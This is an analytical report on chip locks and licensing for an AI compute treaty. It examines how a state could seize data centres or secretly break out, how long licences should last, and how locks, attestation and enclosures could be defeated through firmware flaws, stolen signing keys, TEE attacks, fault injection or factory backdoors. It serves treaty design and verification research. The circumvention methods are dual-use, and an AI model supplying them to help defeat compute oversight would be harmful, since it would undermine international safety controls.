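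The claim about scale is plausible, but Ansari gives no cost per chip to support it, and Petrie and Aarne say such costs are difficult to estimate. The claim also covers only physical attacks, and a firmware flaw could let a state compromise a whole fleet of chips without touching an enclosure.

A state could also plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states. Such a chip would arrive with its seals intact. Aarne and Petrie would thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them, but the testers would still have to recognise the backdoor.

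Tamper evidence is also useful only while someone can inspect it. After a state has expelled the inspectors, none of them can see a broken seal inside its data centre. Ansari's standard is therefore a fairly good answer to covert breakout, but it doesn't settle what hardware should do in an overt one. Ansari doesn't reject locks either. The paper rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for a multilateral treaty but warns that they still need research.

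### Silence as an alarm

In an overt breakout, the loss of signals from the chips is itself a warning. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" message, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. A state that seizes its data centres can keep sending genuine reports, which would reveal the forbidden work, or stop sending them, which would reveal the seizure. It could forge the reports only if it had already compromised the hardware.

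Some gaps in reporting are normal. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Even a failure across many data centres at once might have an innocent cause, such as a faulty software update. A treaty could therefore give the owner a short deadline to restore the reports or admit inspectors, and treat a missed deadline as a violation.

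The reporting interval also affects the warning time. If chips report daily, as with Nvidia's attestation service, a state could seize its chips just after one check and have almost 24 hours before the next. Signals every few minutes would remove most of that delay, and each could be a short signed message that uses very little data.

After the alarm, however, the other governments can see much less, because they have lost the chip reports, which were their best view into the data centres. Harack and colleagues say that satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of a state's computing infrastructure but are of limited use for judging what the computers are doing. Power data don't help much either, because a busy data centre may draw the same power after a seizure as before it. The other governments would know that a race had begun but would have to guess how far the violator had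 got.

### Finding a breakout that the state is hiding

A covert violator keeps its declared chips sending the expected reports and does the forbidden work on altered chips or at a secret site. The other parties then need inspections, power data and intelligence to detect the violation.

For secret sites, Wasil and colleagues describe five methods that need no permission from the suspected state, and each has a weakness:

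- Satellites can look for cooling equipment and heat, but a state can build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water.
- Energy monitoring can reveal an unexplained load, unless the data centre is inside a power plant.
- Customs records can show unusual imports of chips. They won't reveal chips that the state made at home or has owned for years.
- Financial investigators can follow large purchases, which a state can hide behind shell companies.
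- Whistleblowers can report what they have seen, so a state will keep the team small and may cut it off from outsiders.

Wasil and colleagues hope that several detection methods together will catch what one misses. That is reasonable for a huge site but less convincing for a modest one. Scher and Thiergart expect a covert violator to have 5,000 H100s at each site. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so these chips would use up to 3.5 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. A factory could hide a load of that size. Ansari also notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for this kind of detection.

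The people involved in a covert operation may be harder to hide than the machines. Petrie and Aarne think that a state's operation could involve hundreds of specialists, any of whom might reveal it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews, because a government could block its employees from contacting inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could also watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour.

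Releasing the model could also reveal the violation. If observers can check every public model against reported training runs, a model without a matching run exposes the secret project. This should deter companies, which want to sell what they train, but a military or intelligence service can keep its model secret.

A state could also claim to have lost the chips it is hiding at its secret site. Aarne and Petrie observe that this excuse works only if chips do sometimes go missing, so better record-keeping would make it less believable.

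How much warning the parties get of an overt violation depends largely on how well they detect covert ones. A state can train a model in secret for as long as nobody notices, then stop hiding when the run is nearly finished. Even if an alarm from its declared data centres came immediately, the other parties might have too little time to respond.

### What follows a warning

A warning does not stop a breakout by itself, so the outcome depends on how the other governments respond. Wasil and colleagues leave the choice of responses to future research.

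North Korea is a discouraging precedent for relying on warning time. In December 2002 it cut IAEA seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and the inspectors left at the end of the month. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of clear warning. They negotiated and applied pressure, but none was willing to go to war to stop the programme.

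Israel identified a secret reactor in Syria and bombed it in September 2007. Aarne and Petrie cite the strike, Operation Outside the Box, as an example of intelligence supporting arms control. Syria had no nuclear weapons and could do little to retaliate. The United States or China would be far more dangerous to attack than Syria or North Korea.

Governments may also waste warning time deciding whether a violation has happened. A state might refuse one inspection, blame missing reports on a network fault, then admit the inspectors a week later. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model of such agreements leaves out these ambiguous cases, because they assume that any detected violation ends the treaty. A careful violator would try to keep its behavior ambiguous for as long as possible, since no single incident would seem serious enough to justify ending the treaty.

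The parties could shorten the argument by agreeing in advance how to respond to a missed deadline. They would still have to carry out that response themselves against a nuclear-armed state, while the chips it had seized kept running.

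## How far seized chips run before their licences expire

The simplest way for a state to break out is to seize the data centres and leave the chips' locks alone. The chips keep running on the licences they already hold, so engineers can start a forbidden training run. How far the run gets depends on who signs the licences and how much time the current ones have left.

### Whose signature and whose chips

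In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where its owner is supposed to use it. This would help that government against thieves and smugglers, but the government could still sign licences for chips it had seized itself.

They also describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by refusing licences. For a lock to limit a state that breaks out, at least one of the required signatures must come from outside that state. Region locking, where a chip stops working unless it is close to an approved server, is a poor substitute because seized chips don't have to move and the approved server would probably be on the same state's territory.

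Even with an outside signature, who owned the chips before the seizure matters. A state's own companies can prepare by renewing every licence the day before, copying the training data into place and having their engineers ready. A foreign cloud provider is more likely to obstruct the seizure. If it still has remote access when the police arrive, it can shut down its servers, which would wipe out the allowance of any chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch. It could also delete its software and send its engineers home. A state that depends on foreign data centres therefore has to take control before the operators can react.

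### How much of a training run fits into a licence

Suppose the state holds 1 million H100-equivalents and each does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That is 30% of an H100's top speed, lower than the 40% in the earlier examples because it is harder to keep so many chips busy. The whole fleet does 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

The state wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI gives that figure for xAI's Grok 4. It was Epoch's largest published estimate as of September 2025, and newer models may well have used more. If the licences stayed valid throughout, the fleet would finish the run in about 19 days.

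The computing power left after a seizure is the speed of the fleet multiplied by the remaining licence time:

| Licence time left | Computing left | Share of the target run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5% |
| 3 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16% |
| 7 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36% |
| 30 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 156% |

These figures are illustrative, calculated from the round numbers above rather than taken from a source, but they show that a monthly licence would not stop this run. With 2 million chips the state would need less than ten days, so the parties would have to shorten the licences as countries bought more chips.

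The figures in the table are for chips that have just received a new licence. If the issuer spreads renewals evenly over the week, seven-day licences have three and a half days left on average, enough for about 18% of the run. If the issuer renews early to protect users from interruptions, chips have more time left. For example, a chip that receives a new seven-day licence every day always has at least six days left.

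If the treaty allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, the state could also start from a lawful model already trained to that limit. It would then need another 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 15 days. Even a third of a run might be useful. Ansari lists several ways to improve a model without a full training run, such as fine-tuning it or transferring abilities from a larger one.

However, a single training run across a million chips in many buildings would be very difficult. Ansari reports that startups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but only small ones, with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The state would probably get less out of its licences than the table suggests.

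Delays would also hurt the state if licences expire on a set date, because it would lose 5% of the target run for every day it spent installing software. Petrie's off-switch counts operations instead, so the state could leave the chips on but idle for a month while it prepares, then use the whole allowance.

The state would have to keep the seized chips powered until their licences expired, because a chip that restarted would lose the rest of its allowance for good. Ordinary breakdowns would disable few chips. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a million chips would suffer about 540 interruptions a day. If each one forced an eight-chip server to restart, the state would lose about 3% of its fleet in a week. A blackout would be far more serious because the seized chips, unlike unlocked ones, could not resume work when the electricity returned. The state would therefore depend heavily on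 its batteries and generators.

### The price of short licences

The table seems to favour licences of a day or less. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives another reason to keep them short: if new rules take effect when a licence is renewed, a long licence lets owners run their chips under the old rules for longer.

But short licences make lawful users depend more on the issuer. With a one-day licence, a network failure that lasts two days stops every chip it affects. Short licences also give the issuer more political power. If the issuer threatens to stop renewing them, a government with monthly licences has some time to negotiate or find other chips, but one with daily licences has almost none. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone that leverage, and considers this objection more serious than the technical ones.

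Frequent renewal would also keep the signing key in constant use. With the numbers in Petrie's example, the issuer would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second, because every security block on every chip needs its own. Computers can do that, but the key would be harder to protect than one that officials take out of a safe once a month. If several governments had to sign each licence, all of them would need systems that could sign at that rate.

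Existing chips might not even support daily licences. The firmware design in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* requires a chip to remember which licences it has used. The safest place to record this is in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100 for a working life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days, which is enough for roughly 95% of the target run.

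The example licence in the same paper is shorter. It allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which an H100 would use up in about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles per second.

Owners of chips with this firmware could also save up licences. A state that had saved four weekly licences for each chip could finish the whole run after the issuer stopped signing. Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. The embedded off-switch makes licences harder to save, because each one works with only one random number. But a new licence adds to the allowance already in the chip, so idle chips could build up a reserve if the issuer kept signing. Designers could prevent this by capping the allowance.

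These precautions make the system harder to use in air-gapped data centres. *Technical Options* suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that no secrets can leak out along the same path. This works well if the issuer only has to send licences in, but it is not enough if the chips also have to send out random numbers or proof that they have used their old licences. A military data centre might accept a one-way system, but then the issuer could not check for saved licences.

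A licence of one to three days looks like a reasonable compromise for a fleet of this size. The state could complete between 5% and 16% of the target run before the licences expired, and honest owners could keep their chips running through a short network failure. Older chips that can record only a few dozen licences would need a different arrangement.

### Stopping a chip or slowing it down

Ansari describes a 2024 proposal from RAND, an American research institute, to cut a chip to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. CNAS's proposed security module would block the chip completely.

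For a large training run, the two are nearly the same. At 1% speed, the illustrative fleet does as much work as 10,000 ordinary H100s and would take more than five years to complete the target run. It could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 39 days.

The difference is larger if the state runs a model it already has. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. If the chips are only a tenth as efficient at this as at training, the fleet could still produce 1.5 million tokens per second at 1% of its speed. That is enough for 30,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second.

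Under the same rule, a hospital with eight chips would be left with the computing power of less than a tenth of one chip. A flat 1% is therefore a poor compromise. It does little for the small users it is meant to protect, while a state can pool what remains of a million chips. The baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues suggest would serve the hospital better, because it could leave small groups of chips at full speed.

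*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that an expired licence could instead restrict only one of the chip's functions, such as memory transfers. If it restricted the links between chips, a service that fits on one server could continue, while a large training run would slow down badly. Better methods for training over slow connections would gradually weaken this restriction.

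### Training a model and continuing to use it

A state can finish a training run before its licences expire and never need permission for it again. But running the finished model takes computing power for every answer, so a state that wants to use the model throughout its economy or armed forces needs working chips for as long as it uses it.

Licences can therefore still limit use of a model after they have failed to prevent its training. If the state completes its training run on day 19 of a 30-day licence, it can use the model on the seized chips for 11 more days before they stop. This is a real limit if nearly all of the state's chips have locks, but mainly on large-scale use, because engineers can still copy the model to any unlocked server with enough memory.

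Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might be able to prevent such copying by enforcing a rule that forbids a model from leaving a group of approved, locked devices. If that rule survived the seizure, the new model would be stuck on chips that were about to stop working. This would require much more than a licence check.

A state could also skip training and use its remaining allowance to run models it already has. Under the same assumptions, the full fleet could run about 3 million copies for the length of the licence. A week of that might be enough for a large cyberattack or a burst of weapons research. Short licences limit this too, but they cannot prevent harm that takes only a few hours.

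### Farm machines and chipmaking machines

Owners have disabled stolen equipment remotely before. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Some of the machines went as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not start them because someone had locked them remotely.

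CNN's account came from an unnamed contact, who also said that the thieves could still make some money by selling the machines for parts and seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around the lock. The case shows that a remote lock can spoil a theft, at least for a while. But these thieves apparently did not expect a lock. Their machines were also not in use on the way to Chechnya, whereas a state that seizes a working data centre can use the chips from the first hour.

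A closer comparison is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could disable their most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. Nobody has tried it in a war, and an invader might cut the factory's connections before the order arrived.

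The machines also need regular maintenance and spare parts from ASML, so they would probably stop working before long even if the order never arrived. AI chips can run for years without help from their manufacturer, so they would need a licence to create the same dependence. A silicon wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so an invader who could use the machines for only a week would have no finished chips from wafers started after the invasion. By contrast, a state that could use the illustrative fleet for a week would complete more than a third of its training run.

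## Whether a state can remove the lock from a whole fleet

A state that needs more computing time than its licences allow has to remove the locks. Unlocking one chip is of little use, because a large training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands. How much work it takes to unlock that many depends on the attack, since engineers can spread some attacks across a fleet by copying a file but have to repeat others on every chip.

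Petrie and Aarne consider a country that openly breaks its treaty commitments. It could assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws in the lock. A flaw in the lock's logic might let them unlock every accelerator the country owns. If they found a hardware weakness instead, they could set up a routine for disabling the lock in one accelerator after another.

| Kind of attack | What the state needs to begin | Work for each further chip |
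|---|---|---|
| Flaw in signed firmware | One mistake that the designers missed | Copying a file |
| Misuse of a signing key | A stolen key, or a signer who obeys the state | Copying a file |
| Break in the cryptography | A mathematical discovery or a large quantum computer | Computing a signature |
| Backdoor from the factory | Access to the design or production line | Little or none |
| Disturbing the chip while it checks a signature | A method that works reliably on that model | Attaching equipment |
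| Editing the circuits | A specialised laboratory and knowledge of the layout | Skilled work at microscopic scale |

### Flaws in signed firmware

Secure boot keeps out unsigned firmware, but it gives no protection if the manufacturer signs firmware that contains a flaw.

Manufacturers therefore add rollback protection. The chip stores a minimum version number and refuses any firmware below it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* points out that this defence has a gap, because the minimum rises only when the owner installs an update. If release 13 corrects a flaw in release 12, a chip that never received release 13 will accept release 12 indefinitely. A state planning a breakout would have a good reason to delay its updates.

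The licence issuer can make that harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, so that an owner who skips an update soon loses permission to use the chips. This works for flaws that the issuer knows about. If only the state knows about a flaw, nobody will write the update, and once the state has seized the chips it can refuse any update it is sent. The other parties would also need the owner's cooperation to repair any flaw in the baseline ruleset, which guarantees owners a minimum level of use.

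A mistake in the permanent program that does the first signature check is worse, because no update can fix it. In 2018 Katherine Temkin and other members of the ReSwitched hacking group published such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

Petrie's embedded off-switch puts thousands of small locks in the chip's circuits and has no firmware for an attacker to replace. But nobody can repair a circuit after manufacture, and a logical mistake in one lock would be present in every identical copy. A thousand copies of a flawed lock might be hardly better than one, which is a strong reason to mix several designs on each chip.

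### How Nvidia's mining limiter failed

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners do with its chips. In February 2021 it introduced a limiter on the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer operates the card) would carry out a secure handshake. It had also said that owners could not avoid the limit by going back to an older driver.

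The limiter lasted less than a month. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia itself released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted it because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. The failure was only partial, because some other checks still worked. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), cards shipped from mid-May had a new limiter and could not use the faulty driver, but the cards Nvidia had already sold were unchanged.

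Miners then tried to get around the newer limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes programs that recovered up to 70% of a card's mining speed, and one that used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards. When Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, the card's speed rose from 77 million to about 108 million hashes (the calculations that miners repeat) per second. Two models with a third version of the limiter stayed limited at first, but NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

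An owner only had to download a program, so unlocking another card took almost no effort. The case is good evidence that software attacks spread easily and that a mistake in signed software can do as much damage as a stolen key. It is weaker evidence that a treaty lock would fail in the same way. The limiter had to slow down mining but leave games alone, so miners could look for patterns of work that it did not catch. A licence check stops all work, so *Near-Term Enforcement* expects it to be simpler to build. But the miners were also fairly weak opponents. Smith put their reward at about $5 a day per card, and a state would have much more to gain.

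An expiry date on every firmware release would have limited the damage from Nvidia's mistake. FlexHEG rulesets already have expiry dates. An expiry date would not help if the mistake were in the firmware code that checks the date.

### Stolen keys and obedient signers

A state that steals either the licence-signing key or the firmware-signing key could free every chip that relies on it.

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* reports that the group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, including product schematics and information on drivers and firmware. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter but also claimed to be selling its own unlocking tool, so Tom's Hardware doubted some of its story.

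The theft of two signing certificates is better established. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reported that criminals were using them within days to make malicious programs look like genuine Nvidia software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them because they predated a July 2015 rule change. The certificates were for Windows software, and ITPro did not report that the thieves had the keys for GPU firmware. Losing those keys would have been far more serious for a chip lock.

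The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation, which means telling every device to stop trusting it. In the Windows case, Microsoft could add the certificates to a blocklist and send it to its users. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement*, also mentions key revocation. But revocation depends on the device's owner installing the change. It could work well if someone discovered the theft before a breakout, but hardly at all if they discovered it afterwards.

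A government that can give orders to the company holding the signing key may not need to steal it. The United States could order Nvidia to sign new firmware, and China could order its own chipmakers to do the same. A lock whose firmware only the manufacturer signs therefore does little to restrain the manufacturer's home state, even if several governments have to sign the licences. For a treaty between equals, firmware updates need several signatures as well. Petrie and Aarne describe a check in which the chip counts valid signatures from a list of authorised parties and rejects the update if there are too few. The chip could require more signatures for a complete firmware replacement than for a small change of settings.

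Suppose five governments each hold one key and any three can approve an update. Each key has a 10% chance of being stolen during the life of the treaty, independently of the others. An outsider then has about a 0.9% chance of obtaining three keys. If the violator is one of the five, it needs only two of the other four keys, so its chance is about 5%, which is half the risk of relying on a single key.

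The real risk could be higher. If all five governments kept their keys in the same model of secure device, one flaw could expose all the keys. An ally might also provide its signature willingly.

Petrie would limit the loss further by giving each batch of chips its own key. If the issuer divided a million chips into 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. At the rate assumed earlier for the seized fleet, 50,000 chips would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight days, so the batches would have to be much smaller. The issuer would also have to store the keys separately so that a thief couldn't take them all at once. Batch keys don't protect against a firmware flaw, because chips in different batches probably run the same code.

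A break in the signature method would make both precautions useless. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from the public key in the elliptic-curve method that Petrie chose for his main design. Petrie and Aarne therefore want signatures that resist quantum computers. Petrie notes that experts are still reviewing these newer methods, and would add some blocks that use a different kind of cryptography. Since data-centre chips may work for five years or more, designers have to plan for the computers of the 2030s.

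### Attacks on protected hardware, and what they do to reporting

Many data-centre processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing its data. The processor can sign a statement about which program is running there. Several plans for verifying AI workloads depend on such statements.

TEEs have a poor security record. Ansari lists attacks on Intel's version, SGX, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Some attacks need no physical contact with the machine. Petrie and Aarne cite a flaw in AMD processors, which did not properly check the signature on microcode, the instructions that control a processor at the lowest level. This allowed an administrator to load unauthorised microcode.

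In September and October 2025, three research teams published physical attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each team connected a device between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, spent less than $1,000 and attacked servers with current DDR5 memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could make work on an Nvidia GPU appear to have TEE protection when it had none.

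Intel and AMD do not promise to stop these attacks, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia claims no protection against sophisticated tampering either. These companies designed TEEs mainly for cloud customers, who worry about other tenants and dishonest staff. A state that owns the building can attach any equipment it wants to the hardware.

The attacks do more damage to reporting than to a well-designed lock, because a chip needs a secret key to sign reports but only a public key to check licences. The attacks would still weaken locks that use TEE reports for other purposes, such as checking that owners are not saving up licences, because the issuer could receive false reports.

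The harm to verification depends on whether the breakout is covert or overt. A state breaking out covertly would want forged reports, because they make the records look normal while its chips do forbidden work. In an overt breakout, the state has little use for them because the other parties already know about the seizure, and forged reports could delay the alarm by a few days at most.

A registry of which key belongs to each chip would make forgery harder to scale. With an ordinary cloud service, one stolen key may be enough to impersonate many machines. With a registry, a thousand reports signed with the same key would reveal the forgery. The state would have to extract a key from every chip whose work it wanted to hide, and inspectors might find traces of the attack. The published devices also connect to removable memory modules, whereas an AI chip's main memory is inside its package and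 is harder to reach.

Petrie and Aarne had concluded before these attacks appeared that TEE-based reporting was probably not secure against sophisticated opponents with unrestricted physical access. They see it as a temporary measure while engineers build better hardware, to be supported by tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence work. The 2025 attacks strengthen that judgement by showing that a university laboratory with a small budget can be such an opponent. A treaty that relied on today's TEEs alone would be seriously vulnerable, but the attacks do not rule out verification by dedicated devices inside sealed enclosures.

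### Freeing chips one at a time

If a state finds nothing it can copy, it has to work on the hardware, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of chips.

Petrie and Aarne are less definite. They say that feasibility depends on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. They add that a spy who wants to steal a model may need to break into only one device, but a state that wants to escape licensing may have to modify thousands or millions.

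Their factors fit into a simple formula:

**chips freed per day = stations × chips per station per day × success rate**

In an example with assumed numbers, a state sets up 200 stations that each process five chips a day, and 80% of the chips still work afterwards. The state frees 200 × 5 × 0.8 = 800 chips a day, or 100,000 in 125 days. Working through a fleet of one million would take 1,000 days and ruin 200,000 chips. Doubling the number of stations would halve the time, if the state could find enough equipment and trained people.

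The result depends heavily on the type of attack. Suppose each chip has 10,000 security blocks and the attacker has to disable 5,000 of them with separate edits that take one minute each. The work takes almost three and a half days per chip, even if a station runs around the clock. If each edit has a 99.99% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, about 61% of the chips survive. The same 200 stations would then free about 35 chips a day and need almost eight years to reach 100,000. If that chance is 99.9%, fewer than 1% of the chips survive, and the stations free one chip every two or three days.

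Petrie adds that features on the most advanced chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, and that designers could put the lock's transistors right next to those that do the chip's work. Ansari's claim looks sound for this kind of attack.

Ansari's claim is much less certain for attacks that fall between copying a file and editing a circuit. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage, or shine a laser at it, to make a signature check give the wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot. Ansari thinks that even well-resourced groups outside government could use voltage attacks, because the tools are on sale. If a state's engineers made such an attack reliable on a particular chip model, they might be able to build it into a small device and manufacture thousands of copies. If 200 technicians could each fit the device to 20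 eight-chip servers a day, they would reach 32,000 chips a day. Nobody has shown that this would work on a locked AI chip, but if it did, Ansari's claim would not hold generally.

Designers can repeat the signature check so that one disturbance is not enough, or add detectors that cancel the chip's remaining allowance. In Petrie's design, an attacker would also have to disturb thousands of separate circuits, which could run their checks at random moments. Judging by smartcard makers' experience, Ansari doubts that all this would fit into the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each block. There should be room for larger blocks, though. Even at three times the size, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

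Ansari also worries that attackers could learn a block's secrets by measuring its power use. This matters more for Petrie's additional blocks that store secret keys than for his main design, which contains no secret.

### Enclosures as a barrier

A flexHEG device concentrates its physical protection in one enclosure, which allows stronger walls and better sensors, but an attacker has to break in only once per enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say that a larger enclosure, holding a server tray or a whole rack, would probably be quicker to develop. Each break-in would also give the attacker more chips. If each of the 200 stations needed a full day to open an enclosure of 72 chips, again with an 80% success rate, the state would free about 11,500 chips a day and have 100,000 in nine days.

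Makers of secure processors for banks have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades. In April 2025, by Petrie and Aarne's count, four devices on sale from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard. No one had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which the enclosure has to let out, often through openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but they cannot say how much it would cost to defeat each additional device.

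If an enclosure destroys its chip when someone tampers with it, a low success rate would mean losing many chips. But a state with a million chips could ruin several thousand while its engineers learn to remove the lock, and still have nearly all of its fleet. By then, their success rate may be much higher than in the first week.

An attacker can defeat some per-chip protections across a whole fleet by exploiting a shared weakness. One design would encrypt each chip's firmware with the key the chip derives from its enclosure wall, so that a chip with a broken enclosure could no longer read its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that the state would need to obtain the unencrypted firmware only once, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, and could then use it on all its chips.

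Cost alone may not stop a state. If removing the lock from each chip cost $10,000, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, the same budget that Petrie imagines for a secret project outside government. A rich country could easily pay that. A shortage of skilled people, specialised equipment or time is more likely to hold it back.

### Weaknesses built in at the factory

A state that helps design or make the chips could avoid most of this work by weakening the lock across an entire production run in advance.

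The weakness could be subtler than a secret command that opens the lock. Petrie and Aarne give the examples of an enclosure that fails against one specific kind of laser attack, and two circuits so close together that a signal in one disturbs the other. An auditor who found either might mistake it for an ordinary design error. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to protect against with confidence.

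Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. This is a good test for changes made on the production line. But if the weakness was already in the approved design, every chip will match and the auditors will find nothing wrong.

Another approach is to avoid relying on a single manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three guarantee processors from different makers into each device, running the same instructions on all three and following the majority, so the violator would have to compromise two of them. Publishing the designs would also help, since experts from every party could look for flaws. It would give the same information to a state trying to break the lock, but a government that helped to develop the chip would probably have it anyway.

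If factories add the guarantee processor late in production, a state could also divert accelerators before that step. Petrie and Aarne note that this would be harder if the processor were part of the main chip, because the same manufacturing pattern would produce both.

The United States and China, the two likely parties to a treaty, would have different opportunities to remove the lock. Nvidia is based in the United States, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. China would have more influence over chips from its own companies. Each side would therefore have good reason to distrust locks on the other's hardware. Using three processors from different makers would help only if both sides trusted at least two of them.

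### Preparing before the breakout

In the example above, the state needed 125 days to unlock 100,000 chips. That figure leaves out the research, which could take longer than the unlocking. But a state can do the research in secret while it still complies with the treaty. It can study chips that it owns legally, search for flaws, build equipment and train technicians. After the seizure, it only has to apply a method that already works.

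If the state knows of a firmware flaw or has a stolen key, the remaining delay could be very short. Data-centre operators already update firmware on many machines at once, and the state could use the same tools to install its own version. Inspectors also can't detect that a flaw has been discovered by examining the chips, because it leaves no mark on them until someone uses it. A secret firmware attack is therefore the most dangerous possibility, and a state that had one might prefer not to break out openly at all.

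Preparation for physical attacks is easier to notice. The state needs workshops, unusual equipment and chips to practise on. It could report the ruined chips as broken, unless the treaty required owners to hand over failed ones. It also needs people who can keep a secret. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. The deception lasted years before outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. A state's intelligence services should keep secrets better than a carmaker, but the project would probably be larger too.

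A state cannot test everything in advance. Its engineers may free 50 chips in a laboratory and then find that chips from another batch behave differently, or that the success rate falls when less experienced technicians take over. The 80% success rate in the example could easily fall to 40%, which would double the time and leave the state with 400,000 usable chips instead of 800,000 from its million.

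### A lock that no state has attacked

Nobody has built a treaty-grade chip lock, so none has been tested against a state. The closest evidence comes from weaker locks and weaker attackers. Miners defeated Nvidia's limiter, and academic teams broke TEEs that were not designed to resist physical attack. No publicly known attack has broken the best commercial enclosures, but nobody outside government knows how well they would resist a state laboratory.

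Petrie and Aarne recommend a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor and automated checks of what the chips are doing. The programme would also hire independent teams to attack the prototypes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that enclosures meant to withstand an overt attack by a state could become a separate project, because governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such enclosures are possible.

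Secrecy would make it hard for the parties to a treaty to agree that a lock is secure. Makers of secure hardware often keep their defences secret, and a government would have even more reason to hide what its laboratories can break. If American experts reported that a lock had survived their attacks, Chinese officials would have no reason to trust the report and would want to test the lock themselves. If they found a flaw, they would have to decide whether to report it.

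## Chips that were never locked

A lock restrains only the chip that contains it. A state that cannot remove its locks, or doesn't want to spend months trying, can look for chips that never had one. It has five places to look:

- data centres that bought their chips before locks became compulsory
- smugglers, who get chips past another country's export controls
- owners who report chips as lost or broken but still have them
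- chip factories on the state's own territory
- gaming cards and other consumer hardware, which a treaty might leave out

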